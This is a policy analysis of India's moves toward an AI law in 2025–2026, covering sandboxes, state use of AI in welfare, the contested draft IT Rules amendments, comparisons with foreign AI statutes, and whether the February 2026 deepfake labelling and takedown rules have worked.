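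Business Standard's Hindi edition, in its own report the same morning, also said that safe harbour was under review, and added that the law might create a broad risk framework for companies launching new AI services in India. This could matter more than any of the four elements in the list, because India has no general requirement to assess an AI system's risks before releasing it, and the framework could introduce one for every sector. It could also repeat the mistake of the March 2024 advisory if it left its key terms undefined. Its effect would depend largely on whether a company had to assess its own product or wait for an official to approve it.

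The Indian Express also reported that the ministry had asked its cyber laws division to look for gaps in the IT Act and its rules. In November 2025, the Guidelines committee had called for an urgent review of existing laws. If the division's review was the first serious attempt at one, it began about eight months later, after the minister had already said India needed a new law. A list of the gaps would still strengthen the government's case more than its speeches have, particularly if it explained why amending the IT Act could not close them.

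Some of the four elements need an Act more than others. The ministry could probably add some consent requirements for platforms to the IT Rules, and the RBI and SEBI already run sandboxes. New rules on how developers, businesses and users share liability for harm would almost certainly need an Act, because the ministry's power to set conditions for safe harbour is too narrow to cover them.

### How a sandbox would work

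A regulatory sandbox is a trial of a new product with real customers, under limits that a regulator sets and supervises. The idea came before the plan for an AI law. When the ministry launched the Guidelines in November 2025, Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, emphasised "innovation sandboxes", according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The Guidelines' action plan also includes pilots in high-risk areas.

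Aryan's April report describes "regulatory sandboxes that AI products and services must not overstep", which makes them sound like permanent limits on what AI may do. The July proposal used "sandbox" in its usual sense of a temporary trial. Anantam IAS explains that the RBI's sandbox allows live testing in a controlled environment, while SEBI's sandbox limits the number of users and the length of the test, and adds other conditions.

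Suppose a startup has built an AI agent that pays household bills from a customer's bank account. It applies to the RBI for a trial, submitting a description of the product, its security test results and the name of the person responsible for the trial. The RBI approves a three-month trial with no more than 500 customers and no payment above 5,000 rupees. The agent may pay the electricity company without asking, but the customer must approve any new payee. Each customer knows it is a trial and can leave at any time. The startup logs everything the agent does, reports errors to the RBI and compensates anyone who loses money. After three months, the RBI can let the startup offer the agent more widely, order changes and another trial, or refuse permission.

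During the trial, the RBI might relax one of its own rules, such as a requirement that customers confirm each payment with a code. It could not excuse the startup from the data protection Act, because a regulator cannot waive a duty that Parliament has imposed unless an Act allows it to. A new statute could say which legal duties a regulator may relax during a trial and for how long, and which it may never relax. Anantam IAS argues that a sandbox should leave the core duties of privacy, consumer and criminal law in place, and that any exception should be specific, temporary and published. A statute could also create sandboxes in fields that have no regulator like the RBI.

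A trial appeals to the ministry because officials can watch how an agent behaves before they write permanent rules, which partly answers Krishnan's worry about keeping pace. But a small trial can easily miss rare failures. If each of the 500 customers pays two bills a month, the agent makes 3,000 payments in three months. If it sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, there is about a 74 per cent chance that the trial will end without such an error. At ten million payments a month, the same fault would misdirect about a thousand of them. The regulator would need to keep collecting error reports long after the trial ended.

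Sandboxes in public services raise a further problem, because consent means much less when people may have nowhere else to go. A bank customer who dislikes the trial can go back to paying bills by hand, but a widow may have no alternative to a pension office that is testing an AI system to check claims. If the system wrongly rejects her claim, she may miss several months' income before anyone corrects it. The office would need to let her have a person check her claim instead, and to continue paying her while an official checked any rejection.

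### The consultation paper

On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Krishnan had said three months earlier that drafting would begin. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying the paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI". *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026) also quotes him as saying, "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper". If he meant this literally, he had not yet asked officials for the paper when he promised it, so the deadline looks optimistic.

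Safety was to be its most important subject. Vaishnaw also listed deepfakes, harm to users, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills and the inclusion of every section of society. Agents, liability and sandboxes, three of the four elements in the July report, do not appear in the newspapers' accounts of his speech. He may have left them out because he was speaking to a general audience, so their absence does not show that the ministry had dropped them. But psychological harm and retraining are very different subjects from developers' liability, and a single statute covering them all would be difficult to draft.

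Vaishnaw insisted that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal duties with technical tools. In his December 2025 answer, Prasada had told Parliament that the government was already funding work on some of these tools, through research on deepfake detection, privacy protection and cybersecurity at the Indian Institutes of Technology and other institutions. According to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026), the consultation paper would be the foundation of the techno-legal framework.

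Vaishnaw also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks. A statute could turn that into enforceable duties for AI companies, with penalties for neglecting them. Without a statute, it would be close to the voluntary approach that Krishnan defended in December 2025. The speech is compatible with either approach, and the consultation paper would have to choose one or at least set out both.

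On 23 October, at the NDTV World Summit in Delhi, Vaishnaw said more firmly that the risks of AI warranted a law, but was vaguer about when the paper would appear. EconoTimes reported that it would come in the "coming weeks" and seek the views of citizens as well as industry. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors that were adopting AI rapidly, but did not say what the law might require of them. He also wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses, and urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology.

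The headlines again went further than the minister had. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, said in its headline that a law and a draft were coming soon, but its opening sentence said only that consultations on legislation would begin in the coming weeks. The ministry can publish a consultation paper without having drafted any part of a bill.

The month that Vaishnaw had allowed ended on 8 November without a consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation in its headline and gave "global concerns over AI and encryption" as context for the delay.

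The ministry's reason has some merit. If a new generation of models has changed the risks, a paper written in October could contain the wrong questions for the public, and a few weeks' delay matters little when an Act may take years. But officials could consult on the latest models without fully understanding them, by describing what has changed, admitting what they do not know and asking for advice. Companies release new models so often that a ministry that waits for the technology to settle may never publish anything.

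## The case for a broad law that also binds the state

The four elements the ministry was considering in July all concern what companies and their customers do with AI. Some lawyers and researchers want a broader law that also covers the government's own use of it. Officials already use AI widely. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) describes software that watches exam candidates in states such as Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and Karnataka, and alerts invigilators to gestures, phone use or unusual eye movements. Rules for online platforms do not help a candidate whom the software wrongly flags, because the candidate's dispute is with a public exam board.

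### Pattanaik's proposal

*From Guidelines to Law*, an opinion article by Jeet Pattanaik (2026) in the Review of Democracy, begins with a widow in Hyderabad who lost her family's subsidised rice. Samagra Vedika, a platform that the state of Telangana used to check welfare claims, had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a man of a similar name who owned a car, and officials accepted the match. Telangana dropped thousands of families this way and left them to prove that they were poor enough to qualify for the rice. Pattanaik writes that nobody explained the decision and that no law required an official to review it.

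Families that lose their rations already have some remedies. The National Food Security Act of 2013 provides for district grievance officers and state food commissions, and in 2022 the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to recheck ration cards it had cancelled. But these remedies only help a family that has already lost its rations and manages to complain or sue. An AI law could require an official to check the match and give the family the reason before cutting off its rations.

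Pattanaik thinks the contents of the law matter more than whether it passes. He wants India to borrow the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do, and to hold the state to the same standard as business. India's existing measures, such as the deepfake rules and the Reserve Bank's AI framework, almost all target platforms and private companies.

He also objects that a single ministry can reverse most of India's AI rules as easily as it issues them, without a vote in Parliament. He cites the March 2024 advisory, whose permission requirement lasted about two weeks. This objection is stronger for rules that bind the state than for rules that bind companies, because a right is of little use to someone in a dispute with the government if a ministry can withdraw it that quickly.

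A broad AI law could apply to the state and still leave it largely unconstrained. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies to public bodies, but section 17 lets the central government exempt any state agency it names, on grounds that include security and public order. An AI Act could easily contain a similar clause, so whether it binds the state would depend on its exemptions as well as its duties.

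The Act's definition of AI would also matter. If it covered only systems that learn from data, a welfare department could avoid the Act by buying a cruder program. Families would be no safer, because much simpler software can also match the wrong two records, as Samagra Vedika did. For the state's decisions, it would make more sense to cover any automated system that helps decide whether someone gets a benefit.

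### Guidelines without remedies

Pavan Duggal, a Supreme Court advocate, makes a more general case for a dedicated law in Outlook India's *India's AI Legal Crisis* (2026). He argues that because security, transparency and audits cost money, responsible companies pay for them when they are voluntary, but the companies most likely to cause harm do not. He also says that victims of AI harm have no meaningful remedy if nobody can establish whether the developer, the business using the system or the user was responsible. He wants a single authority to oversee AI across ministries.

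His point about voluntary measures is convincing, although competition could weaken it, since customers can leave a careless company. Tech Policy Press' *What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work* argues that voluntary commitments therefore need a competitive market, and notes that the Competition Commission of India found a handful of large companies dominant at several levels of the industry. Competition does not help the widow in Hyderabad, because she could not switch to another government for her rations.

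*From Brussels to New Delhi*, by Giridhar and Singh of the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, took a similar view about remedies. It called for standards of transparency, explainability and accuracy for all AI models, because people subject to these systems had no recourse when the systems went wrong. Such standards would apply much more widely than Pattanaik's risk-based law. A translation app and a system that helps the police choose suspects would both have to be explainable, and most of the effort would go into systems that rarely hurt anyone.

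Parliament could bind the state without passing a separate AI Act. Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?* recommends independent audits and human oversight for AI in policing, credit scoring and welfare. It says India does not need a giant standalone law yet and could put these duties into existing laws or the planned Digital India Act. Amending the food security law would protect the widow equally well. The case for one Act is that exam boards, police forces and ration offices come under different laws, and amending each law could take decades.

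India's digital-rights groups have said more about surveillance and censorship than about the form an AI law should take. The Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in) told Global Voices that AI surveillance was spreading with too little information about oversight, how long officials keep the data, or how to contest a mistaken identification. The Internet Freedom Foundation wants the government to regulate through "parliamentary legislation rather than subordinate instruments that exceed the parent statute", according to NewsClick. The foundation was discussing rules for online content, not endorsing an AI Act, but it shares Pattanaik's objection to governing through ministry rules. The ministry had just given both groups a new reason to object.

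### The draft rules on news and current affairs

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules, which it described as "clarificatory and procedural". TaxGuru's *Draft amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* (2026) reproduces the text. Two of the changes alarmed critics most.

A new rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to comply with any written clarification, advisory, direction, code of practice or guideline that MeitY issues about their duties under the Rules. MeitY would have to state the legal basis for each one and keep it consistent with the Act. Compliance would become part of the due diligence that intermediaries must carry out to keep safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that no earlier rule had tied advisories to safe harbour.

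The draft's other change would extend rules 14 to 16 of the IT Rules to news and current affairs posted by users who are not publishers. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting administers Part III, which contains these rules and a code of ethics for digital news publishers and streaming services. Under the three rules, a committee of officials from several ministries can hear complaints and recommend action, and the government can order content blocked, immediately in an emergency. The draft would also let the committee take up matters that the ministry refers to it, without a complaint.

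Suppose a schoolteacher films a collapsed bridge and posts the video with a comment blaming the government. She has no newsroom or lawyer and is not registered as a publisher. Under the draft, the ministry could refer her video to the committee without any complaint, and the government could then order the platform to block it. Officials could already seek its removal under sections 69A and 79 of the IT Act, and SFLC.in's *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* points out that the draft would add another route.

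Press organisations reacted quickly, partly because they had little time. The Editors Guild of India (2026) complained on 4 April that the government had allowed only a fortnight for comments, and opposed both the draft's contents and its intent. A week later, six journalists' bodies met at the Press Club of India and demanded that MeitY withdraw the draft entirely, according to the Network of Women in Media's *NWMI and other press bodies demand withdrawal of draft IT Second Amendment* (2026). Newslaundry's *PCI passes resolution that attacks infrastructure of censorship built by Modi govt* (2026) reports that their resolution called the cost of compliance "financially terminal" for independent creators and freelancers. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) warned that people would censor themselves. By then the ministry had extended the deadline to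 29 April.

SFLC.in also called for complete withdrawal of the draft, predicting "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship". Its legal objection is that advisories under rule 3(4) would bind platforms as rules do, but the government would not have to lay them before Parliament. SFLC.in noted that an advisory like the March 2024 one on AI models would be binding if MeitY issued it after the draft took effect. The ministry could then use a letter to bring back its permission requirement for platforms.

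In *CCG NLUD's Written Submission*, Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues argue that rule 3(4) would be unlawful. First, the IT Act lets the government prescribe what due diligence consists of, but the draft would make future instructions binding before anyone had written them. Second, like SFLC.in, they object that the rule would bypass Parliament. They cite a 2024 judgment in which the Bombay High Court struck down another amendment to the IT Rules, which had created a government fact-checking unit, partly because it went beyond the ministry's powers under the Act. They add that the draft does not require MeitY to publish its instructions, so a user might never learn why a post was removed.

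Krishnan answered the critics on 7 April, after a consultation meeting. He said it was a "myth" that the rules would lead to the removal of anti-government content, and that any action would stay within existing legal and constitutional limits, according to Lokmat Times' *Claims of curbing dissent under IT Rules a 'myth'* (2026). He said the changes were meant to improve data retention and compliance with existing guidelines, define terms more clearly and make the rules work better.

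He has a point about the limits, since Section 69A allows blocking only on grounds such as national security and public order, and criticism of the government is not one of them. But officials decide whether a post threatens public order, and the platform usually decides whether to resist. A platform loses almost nothing by removing the teacher's video, but may have to defend itself in court if it keeps the video up. Sarkar and colleagues cite an Indian Express report that the central government's blocking orders had doubled to 24,000 in a year. That total does not show how many orders concerned dissent, so it does not prove the critics right or support the word "myth". Krishnan was describing how officials intended to use the powers, while the critics were describing what the text would allow any later official to do.

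The draft has moved slowly since. In August an official said that MeitY might notify the rule on binding advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Splitting the draft would give the ministry its new power over platforms while the argument about news continued. By early December 2026 neither part was known to have become law. The courts were also slow, and on 11 September the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned petitions against Sahyog, the government's portal for sending takedown notices to platforms, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026).

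The ministry kept issuing advisories in the meantime. One asked platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices, including the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory, reported on 2 December, partly addressed the critics' complaint about secrecy but did not cover blocking orders under section 69A. Platforms would probably have to obey it under rule 3(4). The ministry could therefore use the same power to protect users or to silence them.

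Critics of the draft rules also have reason to worry about an AI Act. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* argues that the government's emphasis on responsible regulation also gives it greater control over how AI develops. If an Act left the details to MeitY, the ministry could do much of what the draft rules proposed, and a court would find it harder to rule that it had exceeded its powers. To address the critics' concerns, an Act would have to limit what the ministry could add later, require it to publish its orders, and let the people affected appeal to someone outside the government.

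The bodies now shaping policy are not obviously designed for that. Nadkarni reports that Vaishnaw chairs the AI Governance and Economic Group, which leaves out sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board. Krishnan chairs its expert committee, and Nadkarni's list of the committee's members includes trade bodies and academics but no rights organisation. The group's tasks include sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". This resembles a risk-based system, but the government sorts the uses for its own planning, and nobody gains a right to challenge the result.

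### Three kinds of AI law

Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, recommends that India study the EU's AI Act and South Korea's more general AI Basic Act. The EU's act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk ones, including AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. South Korea's act sets out national AI policy and some general duties, and leaves much of the detail to government decrees. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower and apply only to developers of the most capable models.

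| Law | Who it covers | Main duty | Largest fine | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU, including suppliers based elsewhere | Assess, document and supervise high-risk systems | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, for banned uses | Bans since February 2025; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; high-risk duties originally due in August 2026 |
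| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer it in products and services, including foreign ones | Tell users about AI, label its output and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems | 30 million won, about $20,000 | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties reserved for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
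| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act, partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Giridhar and Singh say the consultation that led to the Act took five years. India has fewer specialists to write standards and inspect systems, so a copy of the EU's Act would probably take at least as long to work there.

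Only a law like the EU's or South Korea's would do much to help the widow in Hyderabad. Both impose extra duties when AI is used in decisions about public benefits. The EU's Act also requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before using it, and lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover frontier models, so they would not have applied to Samagra Vedika, a simpler system that confused two men with similar names.

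Pattanaik wants the state held to the same standard as business, which even the EU does not quite do. The EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses and lets each member state decide whether public bodies can be fined. The second exception is easier to defend, because a fine on a welfare department only moves public money between accounts. A hungry family gains more from an order to restore its rations while an official checks the match.

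### Would such a law slow innovation?

Little of the evidence on how regulation affects innovation comes from AI laws, because their most demanding parts have barely begun to apply. Researchers have instead studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, and some of the results are discouraging. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that launches of new ones fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found that investment in young EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones.

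Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, and those are no loss. Martin and colleagues (2019), in *How Data Protection Regulation Affects Startup Innovation*, found that some German startups abandoned products because of the law, while others built new ones to comply with it. Duggal expects an AI Act to help investment by making liability clear. That is plausible for a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, but he offers no measurements. Sandip Patel, the head of IBM in India and South Asia, praised the government for regulating AI without stifling innovation, according to IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026). However, his company sells AI, and India then had few AI rules that could have stifled innovation.

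The company size at which duties begin also matters. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen estimated that French labour rules for companies with 50 or more employees reduced innovation across the economy by about 5 per cent, largely because companies near the limit had less reason to grow. An Indian AI law could have a similar effect if it set a threshold that an ordinary startup might soon reach. California's threshold of $500 million in revenue is far above that level.

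Duties like California's would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese developers, since few if any Indian companies train models that large. The American developers could reuse much of their Californian paperwork. India could still lose access to some models if it demanded much more than other countries do, because a developer can delay a launch or leave a country out. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days after ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in spring 2023, then recovered. More people also used tools that get around blocks. A brief loss of one chatbot seems to do little lasting damage, though companies that have since built their products on a foreign model would suffer more.

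A risk-based law would place much more of the burden on Indian businesses. Suppose a startup in Pune uses an American model to build a tool that screens job applicants. The tool would count as a high-risk system, so the startup would have to test it for bias and document how it works, but only the American developer knows how the model was trained. The EU's Act deals with this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to the companies that build on them. If India copied the duties for hiring tools without that provision, the startup would be responsible for facts it could not find out.

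None of these costs is a strong argument against binding the state. A rule requiring an official to check a computer's match before cancelling a ration card would take up staff time in Telangana and might delay some welfare savings. It would not stop a startup from launching a product unless the startup sold software to the state, in which case the government could write the requirement into the contract. The ministry's concern for innovation is a reason to be careful about the demands a law places on small companies, but it has very little bearing on rules for a ration office.

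## Deepfakes: have the existing rules worked?

Deepfakes are a fair test of the case for relying on existing law, because Krishnan cited them in July as an example of a problem it had handled. Much of the law he had in mind was in MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), which had taken effect less than five months earlier, on 20 February.

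The ministry had published a draft on 22 October 2025. According to Nishith Desai Associates (2025), a law firm, it was responding to the growing use of deepfakes to spread misinformation on social media, and it gave the public until 6 November to comment. WITNESS (2025), an international organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, welcomed the draft's aim in its submission. Mondaq (2026) notes that the final rules gave platforms ten days to make technical changes. The ministry had evidently hurried too, because six days after the rules took effect it issued *Corrigenda* (MeitY, 2026) to fix two passages that cited the code of criminal procedure but left out the penal code, which defines the offences.

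### What counts as synthetic

The rules regulate "synthetically generated information". This covers sound, images and video that someone has made or altered with a computer to seem real, and that depict a person or event people would probably take for a real one. Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the definition excludes AI-written text. A convincing fake made by hand in an editing program counts as much as one from an AI model. A photorealistic image of a woman who has never existed also counts, but a cartoon of the prime minister does not, because nobody would mistake it for him.

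The rules exempt ordinary editing done in good faith, as long as it does not change the meaning of the original. They also exempt documents, slides, teaching materials and research that use illustrative content, unless the result is a false document. The last exclusion covers tools that only improve access, clarity, translation or searchability. MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, gives cropping, subtitles and blurred faces as examples of exempt changes. The rules have no exclusion for satire or news.

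Some cases are harder to classify. The exclusion for translation applies if a company adds Tamil subtitles to a politician's Hindi speech, but probably not if it clones his voice so that he appears to speak Tamil, because cloning generates new audio. The rules also require services to block synthetic media that produces false documents. A forged degree certificate doesn't show a person or an event, however, so it may not meet the definition of synthetic media, though the forger would still be breaking the criminal law.

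The October draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), had a much wider definition. It covered any information that someone had created or altered with a computer and that reasonably appeared authentic or true, and it had no exclusions. A chatbot's summary of a news story would have needed a label, and a holiday photo with brightened colours arguably would have too. The ministry was right to narrow the definition, since people soon ignore a label that appears on almost everything.

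### Who must label and who must check

The duties fall on intermediaries, not on the people who make fakes. An intermediary that offers a tool for synthetic media must take reasonable technical measures to stop users producing unlawful content, including child abuse material, non-consensual sexual images, false documents, and depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. It must prominently label all other synthetic media made with the tool, with a spoken disclosure at the start of audio. Where technically feasible, it must embed permanent metadata that identifies the service used to make the file. It must not help users remove the label or the metadata.

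The draft applied this duty only to services that help users create or alter synthetic media. The final text adds services that help users publish, transmit or share it. Read literally, the final text covers messaging apps, including encrypted ones whose operators cannot see what users send. The ministry may not have meant to include them, but a court would start with the wording of the rule.

Before publishing a file, significant social media intermediaries (those with more than five million registered users in India) must also ask the user whether it is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. If either the answer or the check shows that it is, they must label the file.

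Users can easily lie, so a lot depends on the platform's check. Metadata helps only if it survives, and a screen recording usually destroys it. Someone who runs a free model on a home computer is not using an intermediary's tool and may never add a label. The platform must then rely on software that guesses from the picture and sound. Suppose a site receives a million videos a day and one per cent are realistic fakes. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and flags 2 per cent of the genuine videos will label 9,000 fakes and 19,800 genuine videos, so more than two-thirds of its labels will be wrong. These numbers are illustrative, but every detector has this problem when fakes are rare.

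### How quickly platforms must act

Press reports differ on what the new three-hour limit covers. DW reported that it covers content the authorities ask a platform to remove. The Pioneer's *Govt tightens AI rules, cuts social media takedown time* (2026) reported that it covers synthetic content that an authority or court has flagged. Other coverage gave the impression that it covers any unlabelled AI content.

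Rule 3(1)(d) sets the time limit, which applies when a platform receives a court order or a notice from an authorised official. It covers all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it, so The Pioneer's description is a little too narrow. The rules set no fixed deadline for unlabelled synthetic media.

| What the platform receives | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
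| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, from the person shown or someone acting for them | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Another request to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |
| Information that synthetic media lacks a label | No specific duty | "Expeditious and appropriate action" |

Bar and Bench (2026) explains that the amendments also extend platforms' existing takedown duties to AI-made content. The ministry consulted the public about labels, but its October draft contained none of the shorter time limits it later adopted. The final amendments cut the time for obeying an official notice about any unlawful post by more than 90%.

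Removals under rule 3(1)(d) are subject to some safeguards. According to Digital India, the government's digital programme, earlier amendments that took effect on 15 November 2025 were meant to make these removals transparent, proportionate and accountable. Since February, officials have needed written authorisation to send notices, and police notices must come from an officer ranked Deputy Inspector General or higher. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026), like MeitY, can trigger the three-hour deadline, and in May 2026 it issued its own notification on sending notices under the rule.

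### A fake video from upload to removal

A hypothetical fraudster sells a useless diabetes powder and wants a video in which a real doctor from Nagpur appears to recommend it. Under the rules, a commercial AI service should refuse to make the video because it is likely to deceive, so he uses a free model on his own computer. At nine on Monday morning he uploads the video to a large video site and declares that it is not synthetic. The site's software finds no metadata or other sign that the video is synthetic, so the site publishes it without a label.

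A patient sends the doctor the link, and she complains to the site at noon. Because the video impersonates her, the site must take it down by two o'clock, and she doesn't need an order from a court or an official. But the site's staff may mistake the video for an advertisement she agreed to make and treat her complaint as an ordinary removal request, which gives them until midnight on Tuesday. If they reject her complaint, she can appeal to a government-appointed committee, go to court or ask the police for help. If an authorised officer then sends the site a notice at four on Wednesday afternoon, the site must remove the video by seven.

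By then other people may have copied the video. Large platforms must now use automated tools to look for copies of removed material, where previously they only had to try. But this duty covers only exact copies of material that a platform removed after a court order or an official notice. If the site took the video down because the doctor complained, the provision does not require it to look for copies. The fraudster could also avoid a match by cropping the picture and uploading it again. The site cannot reach copies in encrypted WhatsApp groups.

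A site that misses a deadline fails in its due diligence and can lose safe harbour. A large platform also fails if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic media that breaks the rules. An error by its detection software should not be enough, because the platform only has to take reasonable and proportionate measures to check what users declare. But the same explanation in the rules also makes it responsible for ensuring that no synthetic media appears without a declaration or label, which no platform can guarantee. The doctor would probably have to sue before anyone knew which of these two requirements mattered more.

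### Evidence of results

To support Krishnan's claim, the ministry would need to show that platforms label and remove fakes as the rules require, and that fewer people are harmed as a result. The press reports of his remarks contain no figures on either point.

The rules are not designed to produce such figures. Large platforms must publish monthly reports on the complaints they receive and the material they remove, but the February amendments did not require them to count deepfakes separately, measure the accuracy of their labels or submit to an audit. A rise in removals could mean that a platform is catching more fakes, that people are making more of them, or that the platform is deleting more genuine videos by mistake.

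Tests from before the rules give some idea of the starting point. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video containing provenance metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that five platforms had correctly labelled only about 30 per cent of roughly 500 AI-made test posts. Neither test measured compliance with Indian law, and platforms may have improved since India made labelling a legal duty. The AI Safety Institute could cheaply repeat such tests on Indian accounts every few months. Without such results, Krishnan's claim rests on the design of the labelling rules, and there is no good way to tell whether they work.

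Court cases provide some evidence about removal, though mostly from people who can afford lawyers. In late July 2026 Nitin Gadkari, the roads minister, sued Meta, X, Google and unknown users over deepfakes and other posts alleging that he and his family had profited from E20, the government's programme to sell petrol containing 20 per cent ethanol. He called the allegation false and sought 110 million rupees in damages, according to The Pioneer's *'Such Material Has No Place'* (2026).

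The Bombay High Court put off a hearing in July on Nitin Gadkari's plea to have alleged deepfakes removed, because Google had not yet received the papers (Mahajani, 2026, *Bombay HC Adjourns Nitin Gadkari's Plea Seeking Removal Of Alleged Deepfake Content*). On 5 August Justice Arif Doctor ordered the platforms to remove the material, which he called "absolutely vile and abusive". Meta and Google agreed to take down the items on Gadkari's list (Joshi, 2026, *Bombay High Court orders takedown of deepfakes, AI images linking Nitin Gadkari*). The judge also told platforms to disclose details of the people who had uploaded the posts (Open Magazine, 2026, *Bombay HC Orders Meta, X to Remove Alleged Deepfake Posts*).

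*Nitin Gadkari E20 Deepfakes* (Benwal, 2026) reports that the judge repeated the order on 2 September and told X to comply. This suggests X had left at least some of the posts up. If so, it had missed a three-hour deadline by about four weeks.

The court did not need an AI law to act, since a false accusation can be defamatory whether or not a computer made it. Enforcement was weak, even for a cabinet minister. A new law would improve enforcement only if it brought stronger penalties or a regulator that could act faster than a court.

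Justice Doctor asked why platforms with so much technology could not find and delete such material themselves, and he wanted a way for victims to have it removed without going to court. The two-hour rule for impersonation was already supposed to provide one. Either the rule was not working well enough, or it did not cover many of the posts because they abused Gadkari without impersonating him.

The order's breadth is a reason for caution, because it covered abusive and defamatory posts as well as deepfakes. When Meta's lawyer said that some of the content might be fair, Gadkari's lawyer replied that he was not trying to stop fair criticism, and the judge agreed that criticism was not the issue. Gadkari can now report new posts directly to the platforms, which can go back to court if they find a "grey area", but few companies will pay lawyers to defend a user's satirical post.

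### Can the rules go this far?

Some officials had feared since 2025 that companies would challenge the deepfake rules as going beyond the IT Act, which does not mention AI. The government answers that the Act is technology-neutral, and the omission is not a serious problem by itself. It is less clear whether the power to set conditions for safe harbour authorises everything in the rules.

The ministry relied on section 87 of the Act, which lets it make rules about blocking content and about the guidelines intermediaries must follow. That power clearly covers a duty to remove a video after a court order, but it less clearly covers a duty to check every upload before publication.

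The treatment of deceptive videos is particularly open to challenge. The rules require services to block synthetic media that violates any law, a category that "includes" depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. But no Indian statute bans every deceptive depiction. If the rules only give examples of what is already illegal, they add little here. If they create a new category of banned speech, the ministry has done what normally requires Parliament.

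The rules are also hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's ruling in *Shreya Singhal*. Since February, platforms have had to act on unlabelled synthetic media that they discover themselves or learn of from a user's complaint, even without a court order or government notice. The government could reply that the court was interpreting a different condition for safe harbour, and that labelling is part of due diligence.

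Courts have ruled both for and against the government on the IT Rules. In August 2021 the Bombay High Court suspended provisions that made digital news publishers follow a code of ethics, finding at a preliminary stage that they went beyond the Act. It later struck down the government's fact-checking unit. But in September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the government's use of takedown notices under section 79. It held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned an older set of rules and could not simply be applied to the 2021 rules. X appealed, but its case and the stalled Bombay petitions against the Sahyog portal are about takedown notices, so even a final judgment might not settle whether the labelling duties are valid.

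A platform that searches for fakes might seem to break the safe harbour condition against selecting or altering users' posts. MeitY anticipated this problem and included a clause stating that removing material under the rules does not breach that condition. The clause does not mention adding a label to a user's video. A court would be unlikely to punish a platform for a label that the rules require, but MeitY was interpreting an Act that it cannot amend. Parliament could remove the doubt with a short addition to section 79.

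### Labels that stay on screen

The final rules require a video's label to be easily noticeable but do not state how long it must stay on screen. A platform could argue that three seconds at the start of a one-minute video were enough, and anyone could then share the remaining 57 seconds without a label. One proposal would require the label to stay visible throughout the video.

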